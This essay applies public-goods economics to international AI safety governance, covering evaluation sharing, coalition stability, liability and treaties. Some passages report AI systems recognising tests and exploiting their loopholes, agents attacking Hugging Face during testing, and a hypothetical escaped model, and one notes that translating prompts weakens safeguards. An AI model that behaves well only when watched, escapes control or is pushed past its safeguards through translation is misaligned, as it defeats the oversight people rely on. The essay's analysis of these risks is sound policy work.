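Unlike a vaccine formula, though, a test can lose its value as people use it. If the questions are public, a developer can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and its model's score means little. Models can also become too capable for a test. Both of OpenAI's Astra models beat AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, so success on that network no longer distinguishes them. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes a cycle in which researchers introduce new tests and developers improve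 on them, game them and exhaust them. Evaluation is therefore a best-shot problem that someone has to keep solving with new tests.

A published test is a bit like an ocean fishery, in that anyone can use it but use tends to deplete it. A secret test lasts longer, but it is a club good because its owner decides who benefits. Outsiders also have to trust the owner about what the test measures. The American standards agency NIST chose secrecy for a platform it announced in July, which grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). As a compromise, Canada's institute proposes that evaluators publish their purpose and methods but withhold test data on weapons and hacking, along with ways to bypass a model's safeguards (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

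### Measures and requirements

Blomquist and colleagues treat safety standards as an aggregate-effort problem, while Barrett treats standards as a coordination problem that needs little enforcement. They disagree partly because "standard" can mean either a way of measuring something or a requirement to meet. The Celsius scale is the first kind, and a rule that restaurants must heat chicken to 75°C is the second.

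Suppose two AI developers each get a payoff of 3 if they use the same safety test, because customers can then compare their models, and 1 if they use different tests. Now suppose a regulator asks both to pass the test before releasing a model. Each gets 4 if both models are safe and pays 1 for testing, so both again get 3. But a developer that skips the test while its rival complies loses the safety benefit, saves the cost of testing, and takes business worth 5 from the rival by releasing first, so it gets 5 instead of 3.

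| What happens | Payoff under a common measure | Payoff under a costly requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Both go along | 3 | 3 |
| Only this developer doesn't | 1 | 5 |
| Neither does | 1 | 0 |

Barrett is right about the common measure, because nobody gains by abandoning it alone. The requirement, however, is a prisoner's dilemma, and without enforcement it would last only if the payoff from releasing first were less than 3.

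Blomquist and colleagues are mostly concerned with requirements, since they compare safety standards to the rules on ozone-damaging aerosols, which made companies give up a product. But "aggregate effort" is an odd label for a requirement if one developer's failure to comply could cause a disaster. The label fits the writing of a standard better, since many people can contribute, although one good draft can supply much of the standard. For example, the first best-practice guide by the institutes' international network builds on an earlier NIST document.

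The network's experience fits Barrett's prediction so far. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight points on which the members agree, including giving every evaluation a clear purpose, making it repeatable and reporting how uncertain the results are. They agreed without a treaty or penalties, but the agreement also required very little of them. Members and industry couldn't agree on how flexible report templates should be.

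Countries that want to coordinate can still disagree over whose measure to use. Two pilots with different native languages would rather share a language than have none in common, but each would prefer to use their own. NIST (2026) wrote in February that its AI centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" as the network's discussions went on. A country whose method becomes the common one doesn't have to switch, and its companies may already have built their tests around it.

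### Who pays for testing?

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science when its members met in San Diego in December 2025. Britain took over as coordinator at the same time (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Even counting every EU country, that leaves out nearly 160 of the UN's 193 members, including China and India.

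AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it tests leading models before their release. Its American counterpart, which is much smaller, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the centre's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, including part of a loan, and estimates that even a minimal version needs $26 million. NIST, whose budget includes the centre, plans to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027.

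The United States is home to most of the leading developers and presumably has the most at stake, yet Britain's institute has at least four times as much money as the American centre, which is not what Varian's summation model predicts. One reason may be that American companies test their own models at their own expense. The centre's budget also probably understates the total American effort, because other parts of the government are involved. An executive order in June gave instructions on AI security to the Treasury and the National Security Agency, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026).

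Private companies supply some tests too. In October the data company Scale, in partnership with the American centre, published DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). A public body can use tests that others develop, but it needs enough expertise to recognise a bad one.

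### What the joint tests found

The network has published three joint tests. The first was a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024. The second tested whether models refuse harmful requests in different languages, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on it. The third was the test of agents. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no joint tests after the third.

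| | Chat test, February 2025 | Agent test on fraud and data leaks, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open-weight | One closed and one open-weight, not named |
| Size | About 700 prompts in most languages | 156 tasks in each language |
| Main result | Safeguards in other languages slightly weaker than in English | Average pass rates of 46% and 23% |

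The agents' scores mix safety with competence. In tasks where the user wanted nothing harmful, an agent also failed if it refused to help, and in some of these tasks it failed if it couldn't get its tools to work. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in such tool failures. The weaker agent's 77% failure rate therefore includes tasks in which it did nothing harmful, and a more capable agent could score higher without behaving any better.

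Both tests used other AI models as judges, and people checked their verdicts. In the agent test, one judge disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient. Some passed an agent that had started a criminal task and then paused to ask a question.

Building up results is close to summation because each institute's tasks reduce the margin of error, no matter which institute supplies which tasks. If 156 tasks are a random sample of all possible ones, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. Ten institutes with 156 different tasks each could reduce it to 2.5 points. But extra tasks don't correct an error that all the institutes share. If they all use a judge that passes one in five of the responses that people would fail, they will measure a true pass rate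 of 46% as 57%, however many tasks they add.

Testing more languages can reveal problems that more testing in English would miss. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English, but 35 unsafe answers out of 375 (9.3%) when the same prompts were translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Zero out of 75 is compatible with a true rate in English of up to about 4%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

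Each test adds to what is known about a model, but the model's safeguards are only as good as they are in its worst language, because anyone with translation software can put a request into the language most likely to get past them. Testing one more language is therefore most valuable if nobody has tested it before.

### Who depends on other people's tests?

Adan and colleagues reviewed each institute's role in the three joint tests. The institutes that led a test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, France, South Korea, Japan and the EU each ran models in at least one test. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any of them, and the United States didn't take part in the third.

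Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent test, but Singapore ran them and scored them with its own tools. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Kenya had Swahili speakers who could spot the errors, but it didn't control the scoring. No Indian institute was involved, even though Telugu and Hindi are Indian languages.

Adan and colleagues warn that countries can take part in this way for years without becoming able to test a model themselves. They acknowledge that the records don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles. Canada is rich, so money can't be the whole explanation. Under summation, a division of labour is also fine, since it makes sense for whoever can run models most cheaply to do so. But it leaves Kenya dependent on others to decide what to test next and to repeat the test when a new model comes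 out.

Tests need repeating because their results go out of date even faster than the tests themselves. A finding about one model may not hold for its successor a few months later. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects, all of which ran on temporary grants, credits or other short-term support. One of them, AfroBench, covered 64 African languages using free computing credits from two providers. When credits like these run out, the existing results keep aging and no new ones replace them.

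### One untested model

Whether testing before release is a weakest-link problem depends on how dangerous an untested model is likely to be. Suppose five developers are each about to release a frontier model. If a developer tests its model and fixes the problems it finds, the model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe if an untested model has a 10% chance of causing one, and if it has a 90% chance.

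| Developers that test | Untested models 10% likely to cause catastrophe | Untested models 90% likely to cause catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | Almost 100% |
| Three | 24% | 99% |
| Four | 17% | 91% |
| Five | 10% | 10% |

In the middle column, each developer that starts testing lowers the risk by roughly five to seven percentage points, which is close to summation. The last column is very nearly a pure weakest-link problem, because the first four developers together lower the risk very little and the fifth cuts it from 91% to 10%.

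A 90% risk is far too high an estimate for today's models, but the danger is growing. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A single careless release matters more as models become more capable. A developer far behind the frontier can skip the same tests at much less risk to everyone else.

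Public evidence makes it hard to tell which frontier models were released without outside testing. AISI tested the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but anyone could already download their weights, so a bad result couldn't have led to a recall. Testing before release isn't always early enough either, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while they were being tested.

### Can rivals share this work?

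The *Singapore Consensus* has contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. It calls some kinds of safety work "areas of mutual interest", meaning that competitors can collaborate on them with little disadvantage to themselves, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. Examples include evaluations, and thresholds that define in advance how dangerous a test result has to be before a developer must act.

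A developer would plausibly benefit from sharing most of its tests. Unlike with a safety method that also improves products, a rival can use a test to learn that its model cheats without learning how to build a better one. If the resulting safety improvement in the rival's models is worth 0.2 to the developer that wrote the test, and that developer loses only 0.1 in business, it does better by sharing.

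Tests of dangerous capabilities are an exception, because a large set of automatically scored hacking tasks is also good material for training an AI to hack. Thresholds are also awkward, because companies can easily agree that a certain result would be alarming and then disagree about who has to stop. Defining the threshold is a coordination problem, but respecting it is a burdensome requirement like the one in the example of the two developers.

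### How far can anyone trust the results?

A dangerous model can pass even when everyone tests, because testers may not find its worst behaviour. Several independent evaluators are more likely than one to find it, just as several research teams are more likely than one to succeed.

Separate evaluation teams may all fail for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, extra teams with similar tests add almost nothing. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, ran into this problem with Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The model's outputs described the situation as a likely test so often that Apollo decided its results couldn't be reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was.

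This worsens what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may be stuck with rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Better tests would shorten the wait for proof, but only if someone invents them faster than models learn to recognise them.

Evaluators also need developers' permission to test unreleased closed models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, from September 2026, says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies or by evaluators they have picked. That is an overstatement, since AISI is a government body and publishes critical findings, but AISI needs the same permission. An evaluator that expects to need access again next year has a reason to be lenient, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it was. The *Singapore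 Consensus* suggests secure test facilities in which the evaluator can't copy the model and the developer can't see the questions. Researchers know how to build these, but developers have been slow to adopt them.

Evaluation results help other countries only if those countries can see them. In a June letter, Senator Budd asked about reports that the American centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but hadn't published it by September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models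 remains hidden*).

There are good reasons to keep some findings secret, such as a working method for getting a model to help with a weapon. Keeping all findings secret does much more harm. The American government still learns from its own tests, but other countries can't combine the results with theirs or check them for mistakes, and may have to pay to run the same tests again. The harm is greatest for countries that have no institute of their own.

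## What kind of coalition does each task need?

A few governments can develop better tests without waiting for the rest of the world, but they can't keep a dangerous model off the internet if a developer elsewhere publishes its weights. The aggregation technology, or how countries' efforts combine, therefore affects who has to join an agreement and whether they have a reason to stay. Their reasons for staying matter because nobody can force a sovereign state to remain a member. Economists call a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

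### Why ordinary agreements shrink

Suppose five developers each value success at 10, their efforts add up, and each unit of effort subtracts 1 from the payoff of the developer who supplies it. If all five agree to do what is best for the group, they supply 3.91 units in total and the chance of success is 98%. Each supplies 0.78 units and gets a payoff of 9.02. If one leaves, the other four still supply 3.69 units, because that is best for the four of them. The one that left supplies no effort and gets a 97.5% chance of success, for a payoff of 9.75. Each of the remaining four has the same incentive to leave, and if another does, so does each of the remaining three. A pair might keep its agreement, depending on how much effort each would have to supply without one.

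Stable coalitions tend to be small under summation. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, trace the models behind this result to papers on environmental treaties by Scott Barrett (1994) and by Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco (1993).

Some large treaties require little that their members weren't already doing. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) gives the example of the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, which required members to cut sulphur emissions by 30%. On average, they had made two-thirds of that cut before anyone drafted the treaty. So a long list of signatures on an AI agreement would be weak evidence of success.

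### When the lowest effort decides

A developer that leaves a weakest-link agreement and cuts its effort can't free-ride on the others, because its low effort sets the level for everyone. In Caparrós and Finus's model of how this affects coalitions, each actor first decides whether to join. The members then choose the effort that is best for them as a group, each outsider chooses what is best for itself, and everyone matches the lowest of these choices.

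Identical actors have nothing to negotiate, because the equilibrium that is best for each of them is also best for the group. But this assumes that they trust each other to aim for that equilibrium, and large groups in laboratory experiments often lacked that trust.

Caparrós and Finus therefore also try a version in which effort falls as the number of separate decision-makers rises, and a coalition counts as one decision-maker. Suppose the chance of success is 90% with one decision-maker and falls ten points with each additional one, so that five developers reach 50%. If three of them act as one, three decision-makers remain and the chance rises to 70%. If all five act as one, it rises to 90%. Such an agreement needs no penalties, because a member that left would lower its own safety along with everyone else's.

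Cooperation is harder when actors are unequal. In the two-actor example, L refuses to move from 0.69 units to the joint optimum of 1.79 because it would end up 0.43 worse off. Caparrós and Finus prove that, without payments, no coalition that raises the level is stable if the actors would otherwise reach the best equilibrium. Such a coalition must include whoever was holding the level down, and that actor is better off outside.

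Even the reluctant actor may agree without being paid if the actors would otherwise do much worse. For example, if mistrust had left H and L at 0.1 units each, L would accept any joint level up to about 1.43.

If members can pay each other, at least one coalition that raises the level is always stable. H and L can form one, since H gains more than enough to compensate L.

### Which kinds of inequality help

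Payments can't always keep everyone in the coalition. The table compares four groups of five actors. Members of each group value success at 6 on average, so the best joint effort is always 1.79 units per member.

| Values of the five actors | Success without an agreement | Success if all five agree | Combined gain | Can payments keep all five in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 14 | 75% | 83% | 0.5 | Yes |
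| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 50% | 83% | 4.5 | No |
| 2, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 50% | 83% | 4.5 | No |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 22 | 50% | 83% | 4.5 | Yes |

In the group with one reluctant actor and four keen ones, the reluctant actor loses 0.43 by joining, so the others have to pay it at least that much. But the keen actors free-ride on each other's payments instead of each other's effort. If one of them left and stopped paying, the remaining four actors would still reach 82.6%. Staying is worth less than 0.01 to each keen actor, so they can't raise 0.43 between them.

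When one actor values success at 22 and the other four each value it at 2, only the first can compensate the others for their losses under the agreement. It gains about 6.2, and the others need only 1.7 in total. If it left, the chance of success would fall back to 50%.

Caparrós and Finus find this pattern for a much wider range of costs and benefits. Coalitions are most stable if one actor wants far more than the rest and nobody wants far less. In the published version of the paper (2020), they stress that agreements tend to gain little under the inequalities that make them stable. The first group in the table is an example, but the last is an exception, since it is stable and gains as much as the two unstable groups.

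In the group with four keen actors, a deal between just one of them and the reluctant actor would still raise success to 78% and give the group about 95% of the possible gain. That pair is stable, but each keen actor would rather one of the others made the deal. Rich governments that all worry about the same careless AI developer may be in a similar position, and agreeing on who pays could then matter more than getting every government to sign.

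Larger coalitions can also be easier to sustain than smaller ones, which isn't the case under summation. Caparrós and Finus describe four actors whose values are 4, 5, 5 and 10. The first three can't form a stable coalition even with payments, but all four can, because the fourth has enough at stake to pay the others. An agreement on model security should therefore probably recruit its main funder early.

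### Who acts, who pays and who has a say

A best-shot task needs no coalition if one actor will do the work. If H pays for useful safety research, L benefits without signing a treaty. A joint project is still useful if no single actor would pay, if several capable actors are each waiting for another to act, or if other countries won't trust research they had no part in.

A joint project adds more when the stakes are spread more widely. A project shared by H and L would add almost nothing to what H does alone, but the twenty actors who each value success at 0.9 and do nothing separately could gain a great deal from one. The United States and the leading developers could pay for most safety research themselves, so trust is probably a stronger reason than money for an international laboratory.

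In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed an AI Safety Project modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN and the international fusion project ITER. It would bring leading researchers together and give them computing resources and access to advanced models. They warned that the project might struggle to get adequate access to models, and that it might not be worth moving safety researchers away from frontier developers.

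Both problems are serious. A laboratory that could study only released models might miss the most important dangers. ITER isn't an encouraging precedent for speed. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was nine years behind schedule and that private fusion companies were on track to overtake it. A joint laboratory makes most sense for experiments too big for any one participant.

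Some proposals for joint laboratories go much further. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes several that would allow only an international laboratory to train models above a certain compute limit. One sets the limit at 10^23 operations and another at 10^24, both far below the 10^26 that Belfield called the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny.

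A joint laboratory for safety research and a monopoly on advanced AI need different kinds of coalition. Two countries can set up the laboratory without asking anyone else, but the monopoly works only if every other capable country agrees not to build a rival. The research is close to a best-shot problem, while maintaining the monopoly is a weakest-link problem. Countries could start the research now and negotiate the monopoly later, if they want one at all.

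Countries will probably find it harder to agree on who controls a joint laboratory than on who funds it. The countries that pay will expect to choose the research, but people elsewhere may bear the risk if a safety method also makes models more capable. A country may not need a vote if it only benefits from the results, but it will want a role from the start if it has to adopt them later, as China would with a method for checking how people use chips.

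### Rules for the softer types

Arce and Sandler study small games with weaker-link and better-shot rules and find that an institution can help just by telling members what to do.

In one weaker-link game, two countries each supply 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 a unit. Left alone, one supplies 1 unit and gets a payoff of 1, while the other supplies nothing and gets 3. An institution could instead pick one of three equally likely plans at random. Both countries supply 2 units in one plan, and in the other two, one country supplies 2 and the other supplies 1. The institution tells each country only its own amount. If both obey, each gets 3.67 on average, which is more than either would get without the institution.

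A country told to supply 1 unit knows that the other will supply 2, and supplying 1 is its best reply. A country told to supply 2 doesn't know what the other will do, but all three choices give it 3.25 on average, so it would neither gain nor lose by disobeying. The result is fragile because a slight rise in that country's costs would make it disobey.

Simpler rules can achieve some of the same results. Arce and Sandler point out that Pacific crises tend to draw peacekeepers from countries such as Australia, while European ones draw more from NATO members. Countries can agree to this division of labour before they know where the next crisis will be. AI safety institutes could similarly agree that the institute in a developer's home country leads the response to an accident there.

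For better-shot goods, Arce and Sandler recommend small clubs. In their three-country example, the total payoff is 22 if two countries do as much as they can and the third does nothing, and 21 if all three do as much as they can. The country that does nothing gets 10 and the other two get 6 each, so the club's members have to accept a free-rider. Arce and Sandler don't recommend such clubs for weaker-link goods, where a country left outside may be the one whose effort matters most. These conclusions come from numerical examples, mostly with identical countries, so they show what can happen but don't establish a general law.

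### Can liability law do the same job?

A government doesn't have to rely on voluntary coalitions inside its own borders, because it can make careless developers pay for the harm they cause. Varian shows that the best legal rule depends on how individual efforts combine.

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the damage no matter how careful it was. Suppose the law made L pay H's full loss of 10 whenever the shared system failed. L would have plenty of reason to be careful, but H would get 10 whether or not the system worked, so H would make no effort. That does no harm under summation if L supplies enough effort by itself, but under weakest-link it makes failure certain.

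A due-care rule avoids this problem. A court sets a standard of care, and after a failure only those who fell short of it have to pay. If the standard is 1.79 units, L does best by meeting it exactly, for a payoff of −0.13, compared with about −1.8 for falling just short. H also does best by meeting the standard, since L owes it nothing if L has met it too. Varian adds that a legal standard gives everyone the same level to aim at, which should help with mistrust.

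The law can therefore get L to make an effort that it would never agree to without payment. But L is worse off than with no law, so it has a reason to lobby against the standard or move abroad.

L also has to be able to pay. A disaster caused by AI could cost far more than the developer is worth, but L doesn't have to be able to cover H's whole loss. In this example, the threat of liability works if L can pay at least about 1.1, a ninth of the loss. If L could pay only 0.5, it would supply 0.92 units and the chance of success would be 60%. After a large enough catastrophe there might be nobody left to sue, which is a reason to check developers' precautions beforehand.

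The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Varian's objection to strict liability applies only to third parties who could have done a lot to prevent the harm. Someone whose savings an AI agent steals could probably have done little, so compensating them does no harm to safety. But fully compensating a company that neglected its own cyber security would give it less reason to improve.

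Three states have already passed laws on frontier developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe these laws.

| State | Main requirements | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California | Published safety framework, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
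| Illinois | Similar to the other two, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | From the start of 2027 |

These requirements make developers' precautions more visible, but they don't set a level of care everyone must meet. The penalties are also small. New York's law covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of that revenue. But published frameworks and audits could help a court decide what counts as due care. Illinois's audits seem the most useful for a weakest-link problem, because outsiders need to know which developer is furthest behind.

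### Do the current proposals fit the tasks?

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty". Developers that train models above a compute threshold would have to let government institutes test the models during development. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the country responsible would have to pause the work. Accredited private auditors would check security and governance, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers use.

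The treaty fits a weakest-link view of dangerous development. Scholefield and colleagues accept that it would need both the United States and China. A pause that depends on test results is also easier to accept than a general halt, since a developer whose model passes can carry on. But a compute threshold can miss dangerous models as algorithms improve, and a reluctant country needs a reason to join.

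Scholefield and colleagues think the most promising incentives are shared benefits and trade. They describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify countries. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. L loses 0.43 by joining H at the joint level, so it would join without payment if it would lose more than that in trade by staying out.

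Trade restrictions would probably work better on small countries than on the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because both have enormous markets of their own. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its AI industry because it can regulate at home. Chatham House also thinks a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis.

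Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the most important countries, the United States and China, but it will still be hard to agree on much. If every member can block a proposal and nobody gets paid, the least willing member sets the level, which is 0.69 units in the two-actor example. Chatham House similarly warns that seeking consensus at the UN could reduce AI rules to the lowest common denominator.

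The parts of the compact don't all need the same members. Ten countries that share reports of AI accidents can learn from each other even if others refuse to take part. A promise to keep humans in control of AI achieves much less if one country with a frontier developer rejects it. Willing countries could therefore start sharing reports at once while the negotiators keep working on a promise that everyone can accept.

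China proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. Rival Chinese and Western organisations would do little harm if each paid for safety research. If they ran incompatible systems for reporting accidents, both systems would be less useful. If restraint is a weakest-link problem, the world would be only as restrained as the less cautious bloc.

Mengesha doesn't think a global agreement on crisis plans is currently realistic. The registry described earlier, in which organisations file plans for specified emergencies, could start with one country, two allies or a few companies. It would need only a set of scenarios, willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the plans. Mengesha wants procedures to be compatible but not identical, so that separate registries can join up later. One model is the International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for nuclear accidents, which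 lets people in different countries describe how serious an accident is without first agreeing on terms.

This fits tasks where each extra participant helps, but some emergencies need every participant to act. If copies of an escaped model are running at four cloud companies and only three have agreed to shut them down, the model keeps running at the fourth. An exercise could reveal such a gap before a real emergency does. Mengesha also warns that organisations may file detailed plans that they are unable or unwilling to carry out.

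### What can rivals research together?

Enemies have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the designs were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

Bucknall and colleagues ask which AI safety research would be similarly suitable. They consider whether working together would make AI more dangerous overall, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give someone a chance to do deliberate harm.

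| Area of research | Why rivals might manage it | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying claims about AI systems | They can limit checks to claims both sides already know about | Hidden back doors, exposed hardware secrets |
| Shared protocols, such as incident reporting | Protocols mostly write down what both sides already know | Countries or companies promoting rules that favour them |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters | Some testing software reveals nothing sensitive | Misuse of the computing power, tampering |
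| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased content need few secrets | Revealing weapons knowledge, or ways to get more out of a model |

They conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on the first two areas than on the other two. This seems to conflict with the *Singapore Consensus*, which lists evaluations among the areas where competitors can work together. The disagreement is mostly about which tests people have in mind. Rivals can share a test for bias fairly safely, but sharing a test of whether a model can help build a weapon may require them to discuss how to build the weapon.

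Bucknall and colleagues rely on their own judgement and don't estimate how useful cooperation would be in each area. A topic that is easy to cooperate on isn't worth much if the results make nobody safer. Verification is an especially good choice because it is relatively safe to work on together and necessary for many agreements on restraint. The paper suggests developing verification methods in public and paying people who find flaws, to guard against back doors.

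### Can members check on each other?

The coalition models assume that everyone can see who has left, but a real country could stay in an agreement and secretly do less than it promised. Suppose H agrees to pay L 1 unit of money for supplying 1.79 units of effort, but withholds the payment if it catches L cheating. L could save effort by dropping back to 0.69, so it keeps its promise only if the chance of getting caught is at least 43%. If the payment were 2, a 22% chance would be enough. An agreement therefore needs less inspection when members can withhold a valuable benefit from cheaters.

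Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible way to check compliance, followed by remote sensing, inspections and finally features built into chips. Customs records can show where chips went, and satellites can find a data centre, but neither can show what kind of model someone is training there. An agreement that limits large data centres should therefore be easier to check than one that limits what models can do. Inspections could provide some of the missing information. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an international organisation can carry out a "challenge inspection" if members suspect a violation. In AI, however, inspectors might also see model weights and other secrets.

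### Are small clubs legitimate?

Many of the agreements that look feasible would start with a few rich countries and companies, whose decisions could affect everyone. This is a fairly minor problem for some goods. Caparrós and Finus show that outsiders never lose when a weakest-link coalition grows, because they can refuse to match any contribution level that is too high for them. The same is true of many best-shot goods, since a country that didn't help develop a security tool can use it or ignore it.

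That argument assumes everyone sees the result as a benefit. If a club restricts chip sales or decides which models are too dangerous to publish, people outside it are made worse off by rules they never agreed to. They have a much better claim to a vote on those decisions than on which research a laboratory funds with its members' own money.

A club that deals with a weakest-link problem also has a practical reason to listen to outsiders, because it will eventually need their cooperation. Mengesha argues that lasting agreements often begin locally and expand as trust grows. But if the founders write rules that only they can meet, the countries and companies that do the least for safety, whose membership matters most, will stay out.

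## When does helping others raise global safety?

A country that does little for safety may lack the money, the skills or the motive to do more. If its low effort endangers everyone, richer countries could gain by helping it, even if they care only about themselves. But help doesn't always raise global safety, and under summation, where safety depends on the total of all countries' efforts, it can have no effect.

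### Moving money between contributors

Suppose two countries have incomes of 70 and 50, and each divides its income between its own consumption and a public good. A country's welfare is its consumption multiplied by the total amount of the good, so it does best when its consumption equals that total. The richer country contributes 30 and the poorer one 10, so the total is 40 and each country consumes 40.

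If the richer country now gives 10 to the poorer one, both have 60. Each contributes 20, and the total is still 40. The richer country has cut its contribution by the 10 it gave away, the poorer one has spent all 10 on the public good, and neither is better or worse off.

Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, proved that this result holds generally, and it is now known as the neutrality theorem. Each contributor's consumption depends only on prices and on the total amount of the good, G, so adding up the contributors' budgets gives an equation for G that depends on their combined income but not on how it is divided. In the example, the equation is 120 − G = 2G, so G is 40 for any division of the 120 that leaves both countries contributing.

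The theorem holds even if people have different tastes, but only if everyone whose income changes was already contributing and nobody loses more than they were contributing. It also doesn't extend directly to cases where people pay voluntarily for two or more public goods.

The table shows what a transfer of 10 does under each rule when the income gap is narrow and when it is wide. The best-shot column assumes that the richer country pays.

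| Incomes | Summation | Weakest-link | Best-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 50 | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| 60 and 60, after a transfer | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 90 and 30 | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| 80 and 40, after a transfer | 40 | 20 | 40 |

When the incomes are 90 and 30, the poorer country contributes nothing under summation. It spends the transfer on itself, and the total falls from 45 to 40.

Neutrality is a problem for international funds. Arce and Sandler (2002) warn in a monograph on regional public goods that if a body such as the World Bank raises money from countries that already contribute, those countries may cut their own contributions dollar for dollar. A global fund for AI safety research could have the same problem if its money came from governments that already pay for such research. One solution is to find new contributors, such as charitable foundations. The World Bank estimated that foundations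 paid for at least $1 billion of transnational public goods in 2000. Another solution is to give the money to whoever can do the work most cheaply.

The evidence for the theorem is mixed. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports a laboratory experiment in which an unexpected redistribution of income left total contributions unchanged, although individuals adjusted theirs by less than the theory predicts. But American public radio stations raised more from listeners in areas with more unequal incomes. That contradicts strict neutrality, though it would make sense if poorer listeners gave nothing, as in the last two rows of the table.

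### Raising the lowest effort

Under the weakest-link rule, each country in the example will spend at most half its income on the public good, so the poorer country's spending determines the level of the good. Transferring 10 to the poorer country raises that level by 5, whether the income gap is narrow or wide.

The donor doesn't always gain, though. With incomes of 70 and 50, the transfer lowers the richer country's welfare from 1,125 to 900. With incomes of 90 and 30, it raises the richer country's welfare from 1,125 to 1,200 and the poorer one's from 225 to 400. In this example, a selfish donor will help only if the recipient has less than a third of their combined income.

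In *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid* (1999), Jayaraman and Kanbur prove more generally that a transfer can benefit both countries under the weakest-link rule. Vicary had argued in 1990 that such gifts can be "made simply to maximize donors' utilities", without altruism.

In these models, low effort results from poverty, but L in the two-actor example makes little effort because it values success at only 2. Being richer wouldn't change that, so a gift of cash would leave L's effort at 0.69. H could raise L's effort by paying part of its costs. If H pays half, each unit costs L only 0.5, and L is willing to supply ln(2/0.5), or 1.39 units. H is willing to match that, even though each unit of the shared level now costs H 1.5.

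| Share of L's costs that H pays | Effort by each | Success | H's payoff | L's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 50% | 4.31 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 1.39 | 75% | 5.42 | 0.81 |
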